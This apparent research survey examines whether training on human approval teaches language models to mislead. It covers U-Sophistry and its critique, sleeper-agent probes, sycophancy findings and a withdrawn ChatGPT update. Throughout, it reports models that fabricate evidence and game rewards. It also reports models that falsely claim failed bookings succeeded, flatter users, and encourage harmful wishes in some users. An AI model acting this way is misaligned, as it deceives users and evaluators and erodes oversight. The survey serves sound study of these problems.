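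OMNI measures learning by success rates, so an appealing description can't make an unlearnable task look learnable. But it measures the agent's learning, not a person's. A task that OMNI's judge labels boring needs a thousand times as much learning progress as an interesting one to be equally likely to come up, so if the label is wrong, the agent will hardly ever practice the task and reveal the mistake. The boring tasks in the game were repeats of interesting ones with larger numbers, which are probably easy to recognize, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder cases.

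Zhang and colleagues were trying to avoid Goodhart's law. Earlier researchers had written formulas for novelty, which agents could satisfy by producing many trivial variations. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing is harder to exploit this way, but its judgments are still a proxy. In the Minecraft-like game the tasks were fixed, so nothing could adapt to those judgments.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a system in which a model also invents the tasks and writes the code for them. The model works from a few related tasks in an archive. A judge then compares each new task with the most similar ones already there and decides whether it is interesting enough. Accepted tasks can inspire later ones, so if the judge favors tasks that only sound interesting, each one it accepts makes similar ones more likely. The toy model predicts this effect, but no one has observed it in OMNI-EPIC.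 Testing it would mean comparing the judge's verdicts, over many generations, with what people can learn from the tasks.

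## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead their evaluators?

Training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, but the best-known experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues trained small language models on stand-ins for human judgment, and people then accepted more of the models' wrong answers than before. Another team later found that the training code had withheld most of the text the models needed to answer correctly. When that team changed the setup, training made the model more accurate. But they didn't test the new model on people, so nobody knows whether its remaining mistakes had become more convincing.

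Wen and colleagues called the effect U-Sophistry, with the U for "unintended". They contrasted it with I-Sophistry, in which researchers make a model mislead people on purpose, for example by instructing it to deceive or by training it on bad behavior. Making a misleading model on purpose shows that such models are possible, but Wen and colleagues wanted to test whether developers will end up with one by accident. Much of the later dispute is about which kind of experiment they ran.

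### Three rewards

A reward is a score that a model's output receives. Wen and colleagues distinguish three:

- $R^*$, the oracle reward, measures what developers really want, such as a correct answer. Finding it may take several experts with unlimited time.
- $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of an individual person, usually someone in a hurry.
- $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic score that stands in for the person during training, usually from a reward model.

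Training raises $R^{\text{train}}$ directly, so a model may learn to exploit flaws in that reward, as the theory of proxies predicts. It is less clear that the same tricks would fool people, because the model gets no feedback during training from the people who will evaluate it later, and many outputs that fool an automatic score look absurd to a reader. For example, one earlier model, trained on a score that compares summaries with reference texts, learned to write barely readable summaries. Wen and colleagues expected subtler tricks to fool people too, because developers build $R^{\text{train}}$ from human judgments and it inherits human weaknesses.

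They predicted that after RLHF, human approval would rise more than correctness and evaluators would make more mistakes, especially by accepting wrong outputs.

### Reading questions and programming problems

Wen and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks for which a computer could work out $R^*$. The first, QuALITY, consists of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers reduced the four answer choices to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second, APPS, consists of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

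The models had 7 billion parameters each, a version of Llama 2 for reading and one of DeepSeek Coder for programming. Both first learned to imitate example solutions. Wen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to raise one of three scores:

- Reading, task-specific: a reward model that predicted how people had judged earlier answers and arguments about QuALITY passages.
- Reading, general: a reward model that learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two models and pick the better one.
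- Programming: a rule that rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem.

Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they instead used a rule that imitated how they had seen people check programs. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule matched evaluators' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators' verdicts and actual correctness.

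The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so the evaluators could only skim or search it. The programming evaluators were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

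The team hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then used a practice round to drop those who did badly, were careless or cheated. The remaining evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and no one judged the same question twice.

### What happened to people's judgments

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose and so did evaluators' mistakes:

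| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each setting. Otherwise, the trained model might have seemed more convincing just because it failed on different questions.

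Even before RLHF, the reading evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the model's task-specific training, they did worse than guessing. If about half of the model's answers were correct, these figures imply that people accepted about 65% of its wrong answers and only about 48% of its right ones. Part of the reason may be that the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, so some of the errors were cases where people were unsure about a correct answer.

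Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, they more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. The programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how hard the problems were. The payment scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%, so Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as true probabilities.

A few gullible evaluators probably don't explain the results, because error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific reading setting, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming. The average rise was statistically significant in all three, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), with ten evaluators. A drop in effort also seems unlikely. Readers used the full three minutes on both models' answers, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against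 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on $R^*$ and had people evaluate a sample of 160 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under $R^{\text{train}}$. This suggests that flaws in the training score, not reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong outputs more convincing. On the reading task, people often answered "not sure" because the training had rewarded the right choice without improving the argument for it. Kirchner and colleagues found the same problem with math solutions.

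### How wrong answers got past people

Evaluators wrote down their reasons, so Wen and colleagues could compare what revealed the original models' mistakes with what hid the trained models' mistakes.

On the reading task, the original model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending one choice and then switching to the other, or by quoting something irrelevant. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its evidence seemed more relevant. One question asked whether the Belphins, who govern the Earth in a science fiction story, are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but both versions of the model chose aliens. One evaluator rejected the original model's quotation from the story as irrelevant. The trained model quoted lines about the Belphins coming from beyond the stars, and an evaluator judged that this was the evidence needed.

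Both versions also invented evidence, but the trained model did so more convincingly. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with economic statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

On the programming task, the original model's faulty programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, while the trained model's could pass all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. In one pair of programs, the trained model's passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the original model's failed the evaluator's tests. The trained model's faulty programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so people had trouble following the logic and relied on tests. These programs contained fewer of the errors that people look for first, such as reading past the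 end of a list.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. A simpler explanation also fits, and it doesn't require the model to have learned anything about people. Training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and people in a hurry write easy tests too, so a program that handles easy cases but fails on hard ones passes both. The effect on the evaluator is the same.

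### A detector that found nothing

Before this experiment, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had found a simple way to detect a deliberately misleading model. They tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model that several of them had helped train to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the request. Their detector, called a probe, reads the numbers a network computes internally on the way to its output. They compared these numbers when the model's output stated that it was a helpful AI with those when the output denied this, and used the difference to score new outputs. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad output a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50%.

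Wen and colleagues made the probe more flexible, tuned it, and tested it on their own trained model, where it did little better than guessing. They concluded that a detector can work on I-Sophistry and fail on U-Sophistry, so developers shouldn't judge such detectors only by their success on models that researchers built to deceive.

That is good advice, but the probe's failure doesn't show that the trained model was hiding anything. A sleeper agent behaves in two distinct ways depending on a trigger, which probably leaves a clear difference inside the network. A model that writes a faulty program because it can't solve the problem may have no internal sign that the program is faulty, in which case a probe would have nothing to find.

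### What the training code left out

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They first ran the original code and, as in the original experiment, $R^{\text{train}}$ rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of the reading questions, nearly always A in some runs and nearly always B in others. Even the model that Wen and colleagues had released as the starting point for RLHF answered B 88.5% of the time.

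A model that has read the story shouldn't behave like this. Chandna and colleagues found that the code kept only about the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of an average QuALITY passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version had enough information to answer the question. The answer was no in 86% to 88% of cases. GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story, so it was a reasonable judge.

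The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It therefore could not check quotations or tell which answer was right, and could only reward arguments that sounded good.

The shortened story contains the answer to only about 13% of the questions. A model that answered all of those correctly and guessed on the rest would be about 56% accurate. That left almost no room for correctness to improve, while arguments could still become more persuasive, so training would mostly have rewarded polish rather than understanding. The estimate is rough, because a model may be able to guess better than chance from the wording of the choices. Wen and colleagues did get higher accuracy by training on $R^*$, so the models must have been able to learn something.

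The code for the programming task had a milder version of the same fault. It limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which cut off about a third of them, and the model's programs to the same length. A model under that limit might learn to write dense programs, which would partly explain why people found them hard to read. Chandna and colleagues thought this plausible but didn't expect it to account for most of the effect.

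They also wrote, slightly too strongly, that the paper never mentions these features. An appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the language model's inputs, although the code supplied part of it, and the main text describes the whole procedure as standard. Few readers would have guessed that the model was answering questions about stories it had mostly not seen.

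### The re-run

Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in one of the three settings, reading with the general reward model, with three changes. They replaced Llama 2 with the slightly larger and newer Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens at once. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They also rewrote the prompts so that the language model reasoned before choosing an answer and the reward model had clearer instructions for judging it. Another run kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the story.

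| Run | Model | Story | Accuracy after training | Reward up, accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Mostly missing | About 50% | Yes |
| All three changes | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Complete | 72% | No |
| New model and prompts only | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Mostly missing | Near chance | No |

With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. In this setting, training on human preferences taught the model to answer correctly once it had the means to. Comparing the last two runs also shows that the model with the new prompts learned so little because of the missing text.

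The missing text does not explain the reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in $R^{\text{train}}$ together with a fall in $R^*$. It did not occur in the last run, even though the model and the reward model again lacked the text, so the new base model, the new prompts or both must have been enough to remove it. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which attributes the original reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information. The runs do support the paper's more cautious argument elsewhere that a result is fragile if it vanishes after a change of model or prompt.

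Their definition is also narrower than that of Wen and colleagues, which required only that the training score improve a lot while correctness does not. If $R^{\text{train}}$ rose in the last run while accuracy stayed near chance, that run would still be an example of what worried Wen and colleagues.

The re-run did more than fix the original experiment's bugs. Its new prompts describe a checker that compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified, and they tell the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. This directly counters fabricated evidence, one of the main tactics that had fooled people. The checker is a sensible addition, but developers who train on ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena don't have one.

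Computing power limited the team's experiments. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and the team could do only one at a time. They didn't test the new model and the new prompts separately, and they didn't retrain the models for the other reading setting or for programming. They argue, though, that the task-specific reward model must have had the same problem because it wasn't given the story either.

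### Better answers can hide worse mistakes

The biggest gap in the re-run is that no people evaluated the new model. Chandna and colleagues measured whether it became more accurate, but Wen and colleagues' main finding was about how convincing the wrong answers were. A model can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more convincing.

Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the re-run, and the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers are wrong and people accept about 24 of them. After training, only 28 are wrong and people accept about 20 of them. Users would be better off overall, because they would believe fewer wrong answers and more right ones. But someone who got a wrong answer would be much less likely to notice, and evaluators would have a harder time catching the remaining mistakes.

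Chandna and colleagues argue that a model would have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people, so the absence of reward hacking in training makes misleading behavior less likely. That seems right for the tactics Wen and colleagues described, since a reward model given the full story could penalize many of them. The argument doesn't rule out a milder effect, because a reward model can favor both correctness and a confident, well-organized style, and training would then increase both.

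### The original team's reply

The two teams discussed the criticisms but didn't agree, so the critics published the original team's reply. The original team said the reward model's flaws were part of the design, because they wanted to simulate poor supervision, and a person with three minutes can't check a long passage either. They added that they had never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving, and argued that an exploitable score doesn't make the exploitation intentional. On the shortened stories, they replied that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford long texts, though the leading AI companies may be able to.

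The comparison with a hurried person is partly fair, because evaluators in the experiment had far too little time to read a whole passage. But they had the passage in front of them and could search it for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues add that in the earlier research the original team cites as a precedent, judges who hadn't read the passage had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a second debater who argued for the opposite answer.

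The reply about shortened texts is weaker. Developers do cut off long inputs, but a team that wanted its model to answer questions about stories would presumably notice that the model nearly always gave the same letter. The reply also describes the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to study a problem. But the original paper had stressed that it used standard, innocuous methods, and had contrasted itself with a study that used rewards designed to be exploited. Readers had good reason to take the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF, and the reply concedes that this reading is open to debate by calling intentionality a spectrum.

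The original team is right that the model wasn't instructed to deceive. It had to pick an answer and defend it without the information it needed, and it couldn't say that it didn't know. A deployed chatbot can be in a similar position when a user asks about a document it hasn't seen, although it can usually say so.

### Other evidence

No one appears to have repeated the human evaluation with complete stories or re-run the programming experiment. The nearest later work is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared a model before and after RLHF on three sets of test questions. The researchers looked for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the researchers report as a 48% increase. In a set of questions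 about a marketplace, all four kinds became substantially more common.

These results fit the idea that an answer can win approval without being honest, and they don't depend on Wen and colleagues' code. But counting misleading phrases doesn't measure whether people believe something false. A reader might rate a vague answer highly without being misled by it. The results therefore support the first half of the U-Sophistry claim, that training can raise approval by means other than improving the answer, better than the second half, that people then accept more mistakes.

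*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared several families of language models. Questions that were easy for people tended to be easy for the models too, but larger models refined with fine-tuning or human feedback still had no range of easy questions that they answered without error. This makes it harder for people to know when to trust an answer. But developers changed the models' size, training data and amount of human feedback, often together, so comparing finished models can't show how much of the problem came from training on approval.

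Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that commercial systems trained on feedback from their own users have already done so. Their doubts are about models trained on the judgments of paid or volunteer raters, and whether Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strong the incentive is for those models.

### Which findings hold up

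The critique does not overturn the human results. In all three settings, people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the original ones while putting in about the same effort. The trained models had learned to mislead them without instructions to deceive. The experiment is still good evidence that people can fail to notice when a model has become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

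The programming result is the least affected, because the models saw most problem descriptions in full. Its weakness is that Wen and colleagues chose a score that rewards programs for passing the two easiest tests, while a developer with 34 tests per problem would normally use all of them. The result is more relevant to tasks where developers have only a quick check, such as when no one has written thorough tests for the software.

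It is unclear whether standard RLHF produces models like these. The experiment used small models, and the one re-run that gave the model the full text produced a more accurate model. The evidence suggests the danger is greatest when a model can't find the right answer but can still make an answer look right. If so, better models and complete documents would reduce the problem on easy tasks, but it would persist on tasks at the limit of what models can do, which are also the hardest for evaluators to check.

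A follow-up could train the same base model four ways, pairing complete or shortened stories with a reward based on human preferences or correct answers. People would judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and researchers would compare false positive rates on questions that every version got wrong. If the model trained on preferences with complete stories still fooled people more often than the base model did, U-Sophistry would not depend on missing information. As a further check, researchers could let the models answer "I don't know", since a model that learned to admit ignorance would probably make up evidence less often.

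## What do people reward when they rate AI answers?

People who rate AI answers mostly prefer accurate and relevant ones, but they also tend to rate answers higher when they sound confident, run longer, look well organized or agree with the rater. Most of the experiments behind this claim date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. In April 2025, a ChatGPT update and an entry on a popular leaderboard showed the same preferences outside the laboratory. Measurements from 2026 suggest that raters' preference for agreement is weaker, and more often justified, than the earlier work implied. They also suggest that models differ greatly in how readily they agree with a user who is wrong.

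### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confidence hides mistakes. They had language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions that changed the style. One instruction told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, and another told it to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers then looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of answers:

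| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between the error rates they found, 20.3% and 24.6%, could easily be chance. But the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in assertive answers and a smaller share in cautious ones. This may be partly because they worked quickly. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and typically made more than £13 an hour, so they usually spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error.

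A separate group rated overall quality, and those ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Good answers may simply sound more confident, so the correlation can't show that confidence raises ratings. The hidden instructions provide better evidence, since answers written to sound unsure got the lowest ratings. However, the instruction to sound unsure also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals more than any other fault.

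Asking raters to score accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their general impression of the answer had apparently affected their judgment of its accuracy.

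### Length and formatting

The same raters preferred longer answers, up to the point where the answers began to repeat themselves. Length can also affect how much people trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions were hard enough that most participants had to rely on the explanation. In one experiment the researchers varied the explanation's length and how certain it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

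People also tended to overestimate the accuracy of the models' ordinary explanations. They may do so less in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People's judgments improved when the explanation opened with words expressing a level of confidence that matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

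Formatting became a practical problem for Chatbot Arena, which turns its visitors' votes into a ranking that developers use to advertise their models. In August 2024 its operators introduced "style control", which estimates how much of a model's success comes from length and formatting. In simplified form, it predicts votes like this:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot x_{AB}\big)$$

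Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $x_{AB}$ is the difference between their answers in length and use of headings, bold type and lists. The estimated weights $\gamma$ measure how much voters reward those features, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Ranking models by $\beta$ gives no credit for style. When the operators did this, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up, while GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell. The correction is imperfect because a longer answer may win by containing more useful detail, and style control removes some of the credit for that detail too.

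In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. The version on the site was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and people could not download it. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to suit human preferences, and they published more than 2,000 of its contests so that people could judge for themselves. The downloadable version then entered the ranking at around 32nd place. Some of that drop may reflect real differences in quality, but conversational tuning seems unlikely to have made the model that much better at answering questions.

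### Agreement with the user

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to win approval in unwanted ways, especially by agreeing with or flattering the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They also often abandoned a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

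The team tested whether human judgments encourage this, using 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model used the descriptions to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

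To make the choice harder, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions, had a model write many answers agreeing with each one, and kept the most convincing. The preference model behind Claude 2 (Anthropic's equivalent of a reward model) scored the sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They judged which answer was more convincing without internet access and without the added pleasure of being told they were right, since the mistaken beliefs were not their own.

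Agreement isn't always a fault, though, and the analysis of 15,000 pairs didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, made that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, and applied it to three collections of human comparisons. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of human labelers 92% of the time.

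Raters in Anthropic's data preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. The gap was often largest when the user was right, but not always. When users made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Anthropic's crowdworkers favored it by 3.4 and Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

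These figures count against the idea that people generally want flattery, but they don't show that the data are harmless to train on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these comparisons, but they point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right could learn to agree with users who are wrong.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon shared examples of it praising bad ideas and encouraging risky decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

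In early May, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial had probably combined to make the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and acknowledged that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

Before the launch, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to go ahead because of the users' reactions. It had used approval both to train the model and to judge the result, so the judgment was likely to miss the fault that the training had encouraged. OpenAI's account is the only detailed one, and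 outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

### Users and hired raters

Thumbs-up ratings differ from the judgments of hired raters. Hired raters usually compare two answers, follow instructions and have their work checked, and they often have to imagine that they asked the question. Users rate a single answer immediately, without pay, and only if they want to. They know better than a hired rater what they needed, but they also have feelings about the answer. For example, someone who has just described a quarrel with a sister may enjoy hearing that the sister was wrong.

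A model also has more information about a user than about a hired rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this makes users' ratings easier to exploit. A model generally has no information about the individual rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters on average. But a user's messages reveal who the user is, so a model can learn to treat different people differently.

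They demonstrated this by letting Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users, retraining it on their positive and negative ratings, and repeating the process. In one setting, the model had to book travel, but its booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure earned bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some approved when it encouraged harmful wishes such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others sound advice, even when only 2% of users rewarded the encouragement.

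The obvious safeguards worked only partly. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the travel assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking people out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change after training because they didn't include the situations in which the model misbehaved.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made their simulated users reward bad answers, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It does show that a small minority of such users may be enough to teach a model to give bad answers. It also suggests that a developer's average rating across all users could look good while the model harms a few of them.

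### Sycophancy in current models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, the newest of which were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree, and counted how often each model endorsed something it should have corrected or questioned. When the models had no information about the user, the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. This wide range suggests that developers can remove most of this behavior, at least in situations that tests cover.

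Many assistants now remember facts about their users, so the researchers repeated the test with a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The rise was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the rise.

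Models also agreed most with people who seemed least willing to hear criticism. Without a user profile, the average sycophancy rate was 34.2% when the message signaled that the user wasn't open to disagreement and 14.0% when it signaled openness. Because the test used fictional users and messages designed to provoke agreement, these rates don't show how often people encounter sycophancy in ordinary use.

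### Answers that satisfy customers

*Machine Bullshit*, the 2025 study in which RLHF raised both satisfaction and misleading language, also tested whether a model still reported the information it had. The model was the assistant in an online shop, where a customer who could see only prices asked for a product with a particular feature. The researchers gave the assistant information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information about it.

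Before training for customers' immediate satisfaction, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases where it had no information and 11.8% of cases where its information showed that the feature was missing. After training, these rates rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the models mostly lacked the text they needed to answer correctly. Here the assistant often gave customers the wrong answer even when it had the right information, so giving a model complete information doesn't always prevent the problem.

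The researchers also checked whether the model had become confused. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and took the probability $p$ it gave to a statement as its belief. They compared this with its claim to the customer, $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 0 when the model's claims closely follow its beliefs or systematically contradict them, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. Afterward, what the model told the customer mostly no longer depended on what it believed, though its beliefs remained much more accurate than its claims.

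Literally true but misleading statements also did more harm after training. On the study's measure of how good their purchase was, customers who received one ended up about 0.49 points worse off before training and about 0.89 points worse off after it. The counts of misleading language are less certain than the counts of false claims, because people asked to label such language hardly agreed with one another.

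### Persuasion and accuracy

Some developers may want a model to change people's minds, and so optimize it for persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and most then discussed it with one of 19 language models that was trying to persuade them. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who had no such conversation, and fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

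Models persuaded people more when told to use facts and evidence than when told to tell stories or appeal to moral values. The instruction to use facts moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, but the claims were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

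The team then trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. For the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Across all conditions, a conversation contained an average of 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0% (about 0.9) were inaccurate. In the conditions that combined the most persuasive choices, the average was 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% (about 6.6) were inaccurate.

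Inaccuracy itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were also no more persuasive. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy more likely arises because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones. It may therefore weaken as models learn more facts, and among models that had received the same training, larger ones were more accurate. But GPT-4.5, one of the largest models tested, made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time in one experiment, about as often as a far smaller model.

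### Ratings still track quality

Human ratings contain a lot of information about quality. In the 2023 experiments by Hosking and colleagues, when one of two answers was to the wrong question, raters scored it lower more than 97% of the time. Their overall ratings also fell when an answer contained any of six kinds of error, though factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals did. Raters are better at noticing faults they can see on the page than faults they would have to look up.

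Developers have also come to rely less on ratings alone. When a problem has a checkable answer, they can reward a model for getting it right. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model, released in January 2025, by rewarding it for correct answers to math problems and for programs that passed their tests. Neither polish nor clarity affects this reward, and DeepSeek reported that the model's reasoning was hard to read. But most questions people ask a chatbot, such as how to handle a difficult colleague, have no answer that a program can check.

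For those questions, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written criteria that a second model uses to grade answers. A rubric can direct the grader to look for errors and ignore length, but it can also bring sycophancy back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a grader favor agreement, and had Claude write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. They then trained one small model on each rubric and another on a rubric that rewarded the opposite quality. In all 20 pairs, the model trained for the desirable quality agreed inappropriately more often, on average 39.9% of the time compared with 36.9% for its opposite. The effect is small, and when the researchers chose qualities at random, it went in either direction. But some rubrics explicitly rewarded sycophancy, such as the one for social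 harmony, which favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

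## Do explanations of AI decisions make people understand the systems?

Explanations of AI decisions sometimes help people understand the systems, but usually less than people think. In several experiments, explanations clearly raised people's confidence or trust but only slightly improved their predictions of the system's behavior. Explanations help more when they state a rule the system actually follows, or when they let people check an answer without redoing the work. Most studies with people are small, and many newer studies use language models in place of people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

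### Testing understanding by prediction

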